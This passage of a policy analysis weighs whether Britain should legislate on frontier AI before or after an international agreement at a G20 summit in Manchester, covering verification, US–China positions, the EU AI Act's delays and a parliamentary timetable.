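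A political declaration is more realistic. In 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, the G20, whose members include China, endorsed AI principles that included transparency, safety and accountability. Those principles gave no country the right to inspect a laboratory. To improve on them, the Manchester text would need commitments that outsiders can check, such as a deadline for reporting incidents to other governments and a named authority in each country to receive the reports.

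A treaty would also need a way to detect cheating. Lord Rees, the astronomer, pointed out in the June debate that nuclear controls work because building a bomb requires large, conspicuous facilities, while cyber criminals are much harder to find. Frontier AI falls between the two, because inspectors could find the biggest data centres and ask what companies are training there, but could not find every copy of an open-weight model on a private server.

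### Agreeing abroad first or legislating first

The best argument for seeking international agreement first is that a British law would have limited reach over developers in other countries. Common rules would also give companies less reason to delay launches in Britain. Markham warned in June that a country could fall behind if it restricted its own AI while others did not.

But the United States may not agree to much. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. If that applies to national bodies, it includes the regulator Byrne's committee wants. The Americans do accept some checks at home. In June the Trump administration set up a federal process for reviewing new frontier models, which Alexander described as compulsory and another peer as voluntary. Washington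 might therefore support testing by national agencies but refuse any international supervision.

China is a separate difficulty. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China moving further apart. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the text. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarises a Politico report that presents Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing" and describes internal disagreements and very tight deadlines. A smaller group could move faster, but without the United States and China it would leave out the countries where most frontier developers are based.

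Britain also depends on American technology. In July, Narayan told MPs that the government was not trying to spend large sums on building a frontier language model. He hoped that securing chips, finding more suppliers and developing British specialities would give the country much more leverage over the next five years, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). If a law angered the US government before then, British users could lose access to new models. But waiting for that leverage until 2031, well after the next election, would leave the Bill to another Parliament.

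The EU's experience shows the risk of legislating first, though mainly for broad laws. This year the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months to December 2027. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, even though their code of practice was about two months late. A British Bill confined to frontier developers would be closer to the general-purpose model duties than to the postponed ones.

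Legislating first can also help in negotiations. The Climate Change Act 2008 made Britain the first country with a legally binding long-term target for cutting emissions, seven years before the Paris Agreement, and other countries later passed similar laws. The comparison is limited because the climate target binds the British government, while an AI law would bind American companies. But British diplomats could still show other governments a fully drafted law. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, saw merit in transnational regulation but argued that Britain should start with its own principles.

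Britain would still need a Bill even with an international agreement, because treaties do not change British law until Parliament legislates. For example, Britain signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in May 1996, after Parliament had passed an Act to enforce it. If the Manchester Compact required developers to report incidents, Britain would need a law to punish companies that did not.

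The calendar is the strongest argument against waiting. This comparison assumes that each session opens in June and that the Bill takes 13 months to pass:

| Step | Ministers start now | Ministers wait for the Manchester summit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | February to April 2027 | February to April 2028 |
| Introduction | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| Royal assent | July 2028 | July 2029, around the deadline for dissolving Parliament |
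| Main duties begin | February to December 2029 | 2030 or later |

If ministers wait, the Bill will probably fail unless it moves faster than the recent examples or a new government revives it. Burnham's plans could also change. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, judged from Burnham's first four months in office that his timeline "could shift dramatically". Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to introduce safeguards before the summit.

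He could pursue both at once. A Bill introduced in June 2027 would still be before Parliament when the G20 leaders met in November, so MPs could amend it to match whatever the leaders agreed. Britain would need the powers to obtain access, investigate incidents and stop a model whether or not the summit succeeded, so those powers should not depend on it.
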